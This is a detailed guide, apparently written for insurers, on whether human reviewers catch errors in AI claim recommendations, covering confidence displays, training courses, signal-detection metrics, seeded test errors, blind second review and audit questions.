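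The doctors received the reminder and the lights together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The 7.6 points are an average over all cases, so they do not show how doctors did when a rating was wrong.

Other evidence suggests that false reassurance can do considerable harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors' accuracy in answering questions rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. Doctors who had been wrong alone adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time when it came without a supporting source and 77% of the time when it came with one. But when doctors had been right alone and the model was wrong, 92% kept their own answer if the model's came without a supporting source, compared with 35% if it came with one. The doctors judged whether a source supported the model's answer, so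 some may already have believed that answer. Even so, a green light beside a wrong recommendation could plausibly have a similar effect.

Suppose 100 of a system's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers without a rating catch 40 of them. With a rating, they look harder at cases rated red and catch 60% of the errors there, but they relax on the other cases and catch only 10%. In this example, the rating helps only if more than 60 of the 100 errors are in red cases.

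| Wrong recommendations marked red | Errors caught among red cases | Errors caught among other cases | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating on the screen | – | – | 40 |
| 70 of 100 | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| 40 of 100 | 24 | 6 | 30 |

With these figures, the rating does more harm than good unless it marks more than 60 of the 100 errors red. An insurer can check this on past cases before adding the rating to the screen.

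Models are not very good at estimating their own accuracy. *The Confidence Game* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence on mathematics questions averaged 82%, while its accuracy was 73%. Staff may also misread an accurate figure. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a confidence figure as the chance that an answer was correct, others as agreement among sources, and others as a sign that the AI had already verified the answer. A reviewer who thinks "85% confident" means the answer has been verified will probably check less. A label such as "about 15 in 100 recommendations like this one are wrong" would be clearer, provided that the insurer has measured that error rate.

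Showing the AI's confidence can also affect how confident reviewers are in their own decisions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and could stay there after the AI was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when people learned straight away whether each decision was right.

### A yes or no instead of a score

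Many scoring systems show a number, such as a 62% chance that a borrower will repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether loan specialists would do better with less detail. They recruited about 150 American specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications, ten in each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. The order of the conditions was random.

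| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 68% |
| The application and the AI's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| The application and whether that chance was above 30% | 69% |
| The application and whether that chance was above 50% | 74% |
| The application and whether that chance was above 70% | 67% |

The message based on a 50% threshold worked best, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact score. The AI alone would have been right in 82% of cases, and approving everyone would have been right in 66%.

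Showing less detail helped because the specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the file. Suppose the AI estimates a 55% chance of repayment, and a specialist reading the same file would have said 40%. If the screen shows 55%, the case for approval looks weak, so the specialist refuses the loan. If it shows "Yes, above 50%", which could also mean 95%, the case looks stronger and the specialist approves. Approving is the better decision on average because the AI has already taken account of everything in the file. Had the estimate been 95%, the specialist would probably have approved with either display.

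The message improved decisions by persuading people to follow a system that had all the information they had, but it didn't help them catch the system's errors. A claims manager who has just spoken to the customer may have information the model lacks, and would then benefit from seeing whether the model's prediction was borderline or almost certain. Dreyfuss and Hoong also mention a fact-checking experiment by other researchers in which simplified signals were no better than full ones.

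The threshold matters too, since the messages based on 30% and 70% did about as badly as no AI at all. The 50% threshold was right for this experiment because both kinds of mistake were equally serious. In the earlier water damage example, a wrong refusal was three times as serious as a wrong payment, so the message should change from "refuse" to "pay" at a 25% chance that the claim is valid.

An insurer could show the simple recommendation by default and keep the exact score one click away. This might suit claims work better than either display alone, but the loan experiment did not test this combination.

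### Prompts to form a view first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a prompt that interrupts automatic agreement. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In a claims system, the screen could hide the recommendation until the handler has entered a provisional decision, or prompt the handler to explain why it might be wrong.

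According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such prompts reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. Explanations can even make people accept more wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, they reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But three types of prompt failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The prompts were particularly ineffective among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people employers most want to reach.

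The loan experiment is not encouraging either. Dreyfuss and Hoong found no systematic difference between specialists who saw the application first and those who saw the AI's signal first, or between those who gave an estimate before seeing the second item and those who did not. However, the AI's signal came first in only 10% of cases, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

In earlier research cited by *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the prompts that most reduced overreliance were often those people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In a claims office, the extra time these prompts take is probably a bigger problem, since forming an independent view of every file nearly doubled the day's work in the earlier example.

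Staff with a target to meet may type "pay" into every box and then look at the recommendation. The prompt would then irritate them without helping them catch errors. The insurer can detect this by checking how long the file was open before the handler entered a view. Limiting the prompt to recommended refusals and a random tenth of other cases, as suggested earlier, should make staff less tempted to take this shortcut.

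### What AI literacy scores measure

Before buying a course, an insurer will probably want to know who needs it, and afterwards whether it worked. It can ask staff to rate themselves, test their knowledge, or give them cases with wrong outputs and watch what they do. These methods can produce very different results.

Self-ratings of AI literacy are common and easy to collect. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 288 Taiwanese teachers rated themselves on statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" and also answered multiple-choice questions. The two sets of scores were barely related, with some teachers overrating themselves and others underrating themselves.

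*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three other studies with 2,765 participants in total. The correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so the exact figure is less certain than the large sample suggests.

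Verí reports that scores on one 20-question knowledge test predicted how well people did on tasks with generative AI better than self-rated skill did. But someone can know how language models work and still accept an unsupported claim because it is well written. The doctors in the 2025 trial had all studied how to evaluate AI output, and the AI's errors still lowered their scores.

Two studies link higher AI literacy scores to overconfidence. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT. Participants solved about three more problems than comparable people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452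 people, who could earn money for judging themselves correctly, found the same pattern.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 Americans to say which short videos were made by AI. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. Those who rated their own literacy higher were more likely to overrate their accuracy and their rank among other people, and to be too certain about individual videos.

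Both studies measured literacy by asking people about themselves, and Xue and colleagues asked about the ability to detect AI content. People who tend to think well of their own abilities would score high on both literacy and overconfidence, so the studies do not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. They do give an insurer good reason to train even staff who rate themselves as experts.

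Overconfidence can also make people rely too little on AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

Training can change behaviour as well as self-ratings. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose whichever of two replies would earn the higher reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel.

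The players rated their own AI literacy higher than the people who watched the video rated theirs (55 points against 51), and the players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. If half of the video watchers had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

Fan and colleagues measured resistance to persuasion, which is different from spotting a wrong date in a claim. The players were less likely to give in to either the charity appeal or the demand for money, so the game may have made them more resistant in general. A claims manager who became more resistant to every recommendation would catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

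A test of reviewers should measure both the share of wrong outputs they correct and the share of right outputs they leave alone, because someone who overrides everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for either measure. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students used a language model in a science task, but their self-ratings predicted neither their behaviour nor their results.

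### What insurers say they teach

Two large European insurers have described their AI literacy programmes to the European Commission, which collects examples of such training. According to *EU AI Act AI Literacy Practices in insurance*, Generali has run a global programme since 2019, with a foundation course for all employees and more advanced modules for those who develop AI systems or work directly with them. Employees must pass assessments to progress, and the training examples come from Generali's own use of AI.

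The Norwegian insurer Gjensidige makes training mandatory for everyone and adapts it to each role. Claims staff who use an AI system receive training on that system. The company also keeps a register of each system's purpose and how to use it responsibly.

These programmes may well satisfy the legal duty to support AI literacy, and Gjensidige's training on particular systems is probably more useful to a claims manager than a general course. But the published descriptions don't cover practice on wrong outputs or whether staff catch more errors after the training. An assessment at the end of an online module usually tests knowledge, which the doctors in the 2025 trial presumably also had.

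### A half-day course for claims managers

The following is a proposed four-hour course for 12 claims managers, with half the time set aside for practice. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite research suggesting that training people out of biases rarely works unless it is extensive, and that any benefit is limited to the subject taught. The practice should therefore use claims from the managers' own line of business, shown in the software they use at work.

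| Minutes | Activity | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Decide six past claims, two with wrong outputs, without feedback | This measures the starting point and is not meant to teach |
| 30 | Learn which facts the insurer's systems receive, when their training data ends, what a flag means and how often each type of output is wrong | Similar teaching did not protect the doctors from wrong advice; no trial has isolated its effect |
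| 60 | Decide eight claims with scores: write down a view, see the output, decide, then see the answer | Partly: feedback helped in simpler tasks, and first-view prompts have had mixed results |
| 15 | Break | – |
| 60 | Decide eight claims with summaries and draft letters, using the original documents | Partly: teachers have piloted a similar format with medical students |
| 25 | Call a "customer" played by a colleague, then record one override and one acceptance | No |
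| 25 | Decide six new claims, two with wrong outputs | This measures the change since the start |

The opening talk is short because knowledge alone seems to protect people so little. It should still give the managers the system's real error rates so they can judge how much checking is worthwhile. The medical school pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), also began with a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then moved to practice with a chatbot.

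Reversed appeals and confirmed software faults are the easiest sources of wrong outputs for training cases. They include only errors that somebody noticed, so the trainer should also add errors found by reviewing randomly chosen files. Each file should look as it did on the day of the original decision, without the later letter of complaint that gives the answer away. The trainer should also remove customers' names and other identifying details.

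Five of the 16 practice claims could have wrong outputs. One might have a mistyped date, and another a summary that leaves out an exclusion. Another wrong output should carry a high confidence rating, so that managers see that a confident output can be wrong while a mistake can do no harm. At least two of the correct outputs should look suspicious at first, because managers also need practice in accepting good recommendations.

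A real system might be wrong in only 5% of cases, so 16 claims would contain fewer than one error on average. The higher error rate in training gives people errors to find. But the trainer has to say clearly that this rate is artificial, or the managers may return to their desks expecting every third recommendation to be wrong.

**Feedback.** After each practice claim, the managers see the right decision, the page that settles it and how the rest of the group decided. This is probably the most important part of the course, because claims managers rarely find out at work whether they were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used an AI's stated confidence to guess whether its answer was correct, and found out immediately after each guess. They learned to correct for ratings that were too high or too low, and even for ratings where higher confidence meant lower accuracy.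 Reading a claims file is much harder than reading one number, so managers will probably learn more slowly.

To measure the change, half of the managers should take one set of six test claims before the practice and the other set after it, and the rest should take them in the reverse order. Otherwise an easier final set would look like progress. Two wrong outputs per manager in each set are too few to grade anyone individually, but the group as a whole has 24 chances to catch an error before the practice and 24 after it. If the managers caught 10 errors at the start and 17 at the end, and still accepted nearly all of the correct outputs, the course would look worthwhile. Only tests during ordinary work, such as deliberately planted errors, can show whether the improvement lasts.

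A reasonable starting point for refresher training is 20 minutes a month, in which the managers review three recent claims and get immediate feedback. One claim should have no automated output, so that the managers keep practising their own assessment. The insurer should add a session whenever it changes a model or finds a new type of fault, since advice about last year's document reader may be useless for this year's. No trial described here tested how often reviewers need refreshers. An insurer could find out by giving half its teams a session every month and the other half one every quarter, then comparing how many wrong outputs each group catches.

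## How to test whether human review works

Practice cases show whether reviewers can catch errors in training, but an employer also needs to know whether they catch them in ordinary work. Many insurers already have figures on how often reviewers override the system, how long they spend on each case, and how many refusals the company reverses on appeal. All three can reveal a problem, but none can show that review works.

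### Why the usual figures mislead

An external audit of Viogén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites this audit and notes that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about independent judgment. If 10% of the recommendations were wrong, officers followed at least half of the wrong ones, because they overrode only 5% of all recommendations.

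Suppose an insurer's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. Reviewers override 30, correcting 20 errors and replacing 10 right decisions with wrong ones. They have caught 25% of the errors, overturned about 1% of the correct recommendations and cut the number of wrong decisions from 80 to 70.

The monthly statistics would show only an override rate of 3%. The rate would be the same if the system had made just 22 errors and the reviewers had caught 20 of them, which would be excellent work. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to investigate. Britain's data protection regulator similarly wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

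Time per case is informative only when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors. But a handler may leave a file open for 15 minutes while on the phone about another claim.

Appeal reversals give a distorted measure of errors because only some people appeal. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that mainly cover Americans over 65, refused 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. If a successful appeal means that the refusal was wrong, the error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 9% (if every unappealed refusal was right) to 98% (if every one was wrong).

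The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used a better method for its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, drawing a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals from one week in June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some cases. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The insurers had reversed only about 3%, according to Advisory Board (2022).

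A change in the reversal rate is also hard to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that between 43% and 67% of appeals succeeded, depending on the type of insurance. Some of the difference may come from which patients appeal and what new evidence they send. A falling rate could mean that decisions have improved or that people with strong cases have stopped appealing.

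Employers have to measure how reviewers behave, because asking them whether they check the outputs is not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude. A reviewer can also sincerely report having checked an output and still have accepted an error. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

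### Separating skill from reluctance

A reviewer may miss an error because it looks the same as a correct output, or may suspect an error but not act on it. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes these two problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it for people who oversee AI.

It needs two percentages: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override (*H*, for hits) and the share of right outputs that they override (*F*, for false alarms). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas:

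d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. Most spreadsheets provide it as NORM.S.INV. The value d′ ("d prime") measures how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, and is 0 when they do no better than chance. The value c measures their reluctance to override.

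In the example, *H* is 20 ÷ 80 = 25% and *F* is 10 ÷ 920 ≈ 1.1%, so

d′ ≈ −0.67 − (−2.29) ≈ 1.6

c ≈ −½ × (−0.67 − 2.29) ≈ 1.5.

A d′ of 1.6 is fairly good. Reviewers with this skill and no reluctance to override (c = 0) would catch about 79% of the errors. But they would also overturn 21% of the correct outputs (about 190), so some reluctance is sensible when errors are rare.

How much is sensible depends on the costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it simplifies to

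β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a wrong override ÷ cost of a missed error).

Reviewers should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. This corresponds to c = ln(β) ÷ d′. If missing a wrong output is as harmful as overriding a right one, β is 920 ÷ 80 = 11.5 and the best c is about 1.5, so these reviewers are already as cautious about overriding as they should be.

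If all 1,000 outputs are recommended refusals and the losses are those in the earlier water damage example (£9,000 for a wrong refusal and £3,000 for a wrong payment), β falls to 3.8 and the best c falls to about 0.8.

| | Errors caught | Right outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 80 | £720,000 |
| The reviewers now | 20 | 10 | 70 | £570,000 |
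| Same skill, best threshold | 39 | 47 | 88 | £510,000 |

With the best threshold, the reviewers would make more mistakes in total, but the insurer and its customers would lose less because most of the extra mistakes would be the cheaper kind. An insurer that judged its reviewers only by their number of mistakes would push them away from that threshold.

In this second case, the staff can recognise many of the errors they let through. The insurer should therefore look at incentives and authority, such as the blame attached to wrong overrides, before it buys more training.

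Reviewers can also produce these numbers without being reluctant to overturn decisions. If a quarter of the errors are obvious, such as a wrong date, and the rest are undetectable from the file, reviewers will catch 25% of the errors and overturn very little. The formulas cannot distinguish this situation from reluctance because they assume that the evidence varies smoothly from case to case. They also cannot identify a team in which one person catches every error and three approve every decision.

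A simple test is to have reviewers rate their doubt from 1 to 5 with each decision. If they report high doubt about the errors they let through, they noticed something but didn't act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) found signs of this among experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They identified 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

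### A screen that only increased agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show why an insurer should look at both percentages before concluding that a new screen helps. They asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system that combined photographs with technical data gave advice on each car and was right 75% of the time.

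The simplest display showed only the overall advice. The most detailed one added separate assessments of the photographs and the data, with an explanation for each.

| | Overall advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.6 |

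The last two rows apply the formulas above to the published percentages. A software vendor could truthfully advertise the five-point rise in accuracy, but people were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. They mainly agreed with the advice more often, which improved accuracy because the advice was usually right.

Much of the effect came from cars for which the two assessments agreed. When people could see this agreement, they overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not. But the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same AI model, so they could share its mistakes. An insurer that shows "photographs and policy data agree" beside a recommendation could have the same problem.

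The software made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, but they still accepted most of the wrong advice, so a minimum viewing time does not guarantee careful review. The participants were members of the public, and trained claims staff would probably have a higher d′.

### Seeded errors

To calculate either percentage, an insurer has to know which outputs were wrong. It can find out by planting errors, by having a second person decide the same cases, or by waiting to see how the cases turn out.

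A seeded error is a case with a known wrong output, placed among real work to see whether reviewers catch it. Many airports do this with X-ray screening. Software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener finds out afterwards whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners become less inclined to report threats when threats are rare. The inserted images make threats more frequent and provide feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Screeners typically catch 80–90% of the inserted images. At many European airports, anyone below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

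The images are not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Staff who learn to spot the fakes will score well without getting better at the job. In insurance, staff could recognise a seeded claim by its lack of call history or odd policy number.

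The safest way to make a test file is to copy a closed file, replace the identifying details and introduce a single fault. Across the test files, the faults should resemble the mix found in real files, including omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Human reviewers may differ from AI systems, but a test made up only of mistyped dates would probably also overstate how well they catch errors.

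Seeding must not harm real customers, so the insurer needs some safeguards:

- Every seeded claim belongs to an invented customer. A wrong output planted in a live claim could cost somebody a payment if the reviewer missed it.
- The software blocks payments and letters for these files, and a colleague answers calls to the invented plumber.
- One person outside the team keeps a list of the seeded files and removes them from the claims statistics and from any data used to retrain the model.
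- The insurer pauses the test after a storm, when real customers would wait longer.

Staff should know that seeding happens, but not when, and should see their result soon after each decision. The ICO's *Human review*, the British regulator's audit guidance, lists a similar exercise as an option and calls it "mystery shopping". A seed should count as caught only if the reviewer changes the decision or escalates the case, since noticing a problem without acting on it does not help the customer.

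Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The insurer would need about 370 seeded errors to narrow the interval to five points either side. It would need roughly 95 before a change and 95 after it to reliably detect an improvement from 40% to 60%. A reviewer who catches two out of five could have a true rate anywhere between 12% and 77%, so the insurer should not withhold a bonus because of that result.

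Seeding also cannot show how often the real system is wrong. If seeds are frequent, reviewers may become more suspicious than in normal work, which would make the measured detection rate too high. One seed per reviewer per week, or about one in 200 files, should limit this effect. At that rate, a team of ten would need five weeks to review 50 seeds.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, an experienced colleague decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision and may be influenced by it. If the reviewers disagree, a third person should settle the case, because the second reviewer may be wrong.

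This method measures the system's error rate on real work and reveals wrong overrides, which seeded errors cannot. It is less precise in measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the 1,000-case example, a sample of 200 would contain about 16 wrong recommendations, of which the reviewers would have caught four. The interval for the error rate would be 5% to 13%, which is useful, but the interval for the share of errors caught would be 10% to 50%.

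The insurer can improve the sample by taking extra cases from rare types of claim and claims the system recommended refusing, then weighting the results to match the actual mix of claims. The EDPS recommends more intensive sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that this kind of check usually comes after the decision has taken effect, and that customers outside the sample get no correction.

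### Following up outcomes

The third method is to record what happens later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI in their own research. They would record whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects appeared afterwards, grouped by severity, and how long these took to surface.

An insurer could follow a random set of closed claims for a year and record reopened files, complaints, successful appeals and payments that turned out to be fraudulent. It should compare claims of the same age, because a claim closed in January has had more time for problems to appear than one closed in June. An increase in these problems could mean that the reviewers have become less careful or that the system is making more mistakes. Outcomes alone do not show which is happening, and they leave out customers who gave up instead of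 complaining or appealing.

The estimates of staff time below are rough. They assume 90 minutes to build a seeded file, 15 minutes to review it and 45 minutes to decide a claim from scratch.

| Test | Cost | Best for | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seeded errors | About 90 hours | The share of errors caught | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review of 200 cases | About 150 hours, plus disputed cases | The system's error rate and wrong overrides | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
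| Outcome follow-up | Little labour, but months or years of waiting | Harm that reached customers | Wrong refusals that nobody challenged |

A medium-sized claims department could reasonably do one blind review a year, while continuously seeding errors at a low rate and tracking outcomes. A small broker could start by having a colleague reassess 30 recent refusals.

### What an auditor or supervisor should ask to see

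Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of auditing human oversight. A checklist confirms details such as whether staff have received training and whether a stop button exists. It takes little effort, but a department that catches no errors could pass it. Testing whether people catch errors gives real evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another department. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist gives unclear results.

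An auditor of an insurer could ask for:

- the system's error rate in a random sample, broken down by product and customer group
- the share of wrong outputs that reviewers corrected and the share of right ones they overturned, with the number of cases behind each figure
- the sampling method and the acceptable error rate, with proof that the insurer set both before it saw the results
- the log of overrides, including the reasons
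- the number of cases per reviewer per day, and the time a careful person needs for one
- the targets and appraisal criteria for reviewers, and the rules on who may override what
- the changes the insurer made after its last test.

Most of these correspond to items in the ICO's guidance, under which the insurer should also report test results to senior management. The auditor, rather than the insurer, should then pick ten accepted recommendations and ask the reviewers to explain them from the file. Their explanations can show whether anyone opened the documents, though ten cases are too few to establish an error rate.

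### What to change

Poor results can have several causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training as obstacles to noticing that a system has gone wrong. An insurer can tell some of these apart by giving the same staff comparable seeded cases under different conditions.

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch far more errors when they have twice as long | Workload: fewer cases per person, or review of high-risk cases only |
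| They catch far more when the original document is open beside the output | Screen |
| They report doubts about wrong outputs but accept them | Authority, targets and the way managers treat wrong overrides |
| They overturn many right outputs | Feedback on the system's real error rate, and a second person for overrides |
| They miss errors even with enough time and all the documents | Staff: training first, then more experienced reviewers |
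| The second review finds many errors of one type | Model: repair it, or stop using it for those cases |

If reviewers judge cases well alone but poorly after seeing the system's output, the insurer could keep the two judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes having a person and an AI system decide independently, with a second person settling any disagreement. If people are right in 85% of yes-or-no cases and the system in 92%, the paper's formula gives about 96% correct decisions, and about one case in five needs a second person. The formula assumes that people and the system make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same misleading document.

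### When to stop calling review a safeguard

Organisations should compare reviewed decisions with what would have happened if staff had accepted every recommendation, as Recchia and colleagues argue. This comparison can show that review makes decisions less accurate. In the used-car experiment, the system was right 75% of the time, but people who had its advice were right only 62–67% of the time. An insurer with a similar result should not describe its reviewers as protection against the system's mistakes.

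The organisation should also stop making the claim if reviewers cannot change the outcome or do not have time to read the file. It can establish either without a seeded test. EDPS recommends a presumption of automation where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation treats the system as if it were operating by itself. Decisions that reviewers rubber-stamp may also count legally as solely automated, and ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies this to a manager's rejections of low-scoring job candidates.

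The insurer then has to decide whether the system's own error rate is acceptable. If 8% of recommended refusals are wrong and nobody reliably catches them, the insurer could let the system approve claims but send every recommended refusal to a person with enough time to decide the claim from the file. If it doesn't have the staff for that, it should stop automating refusals until it does.

Review in the 1,000-case example is still worth paying for. At 15 minutes per case, it takes 250 hours and, with the losses assumed above, saves £150,000. But it leaves three-quarters of the system's errors uncorrected. The insurer should give its board and supervisor that figure instead of assuring them that a person checks every decision.
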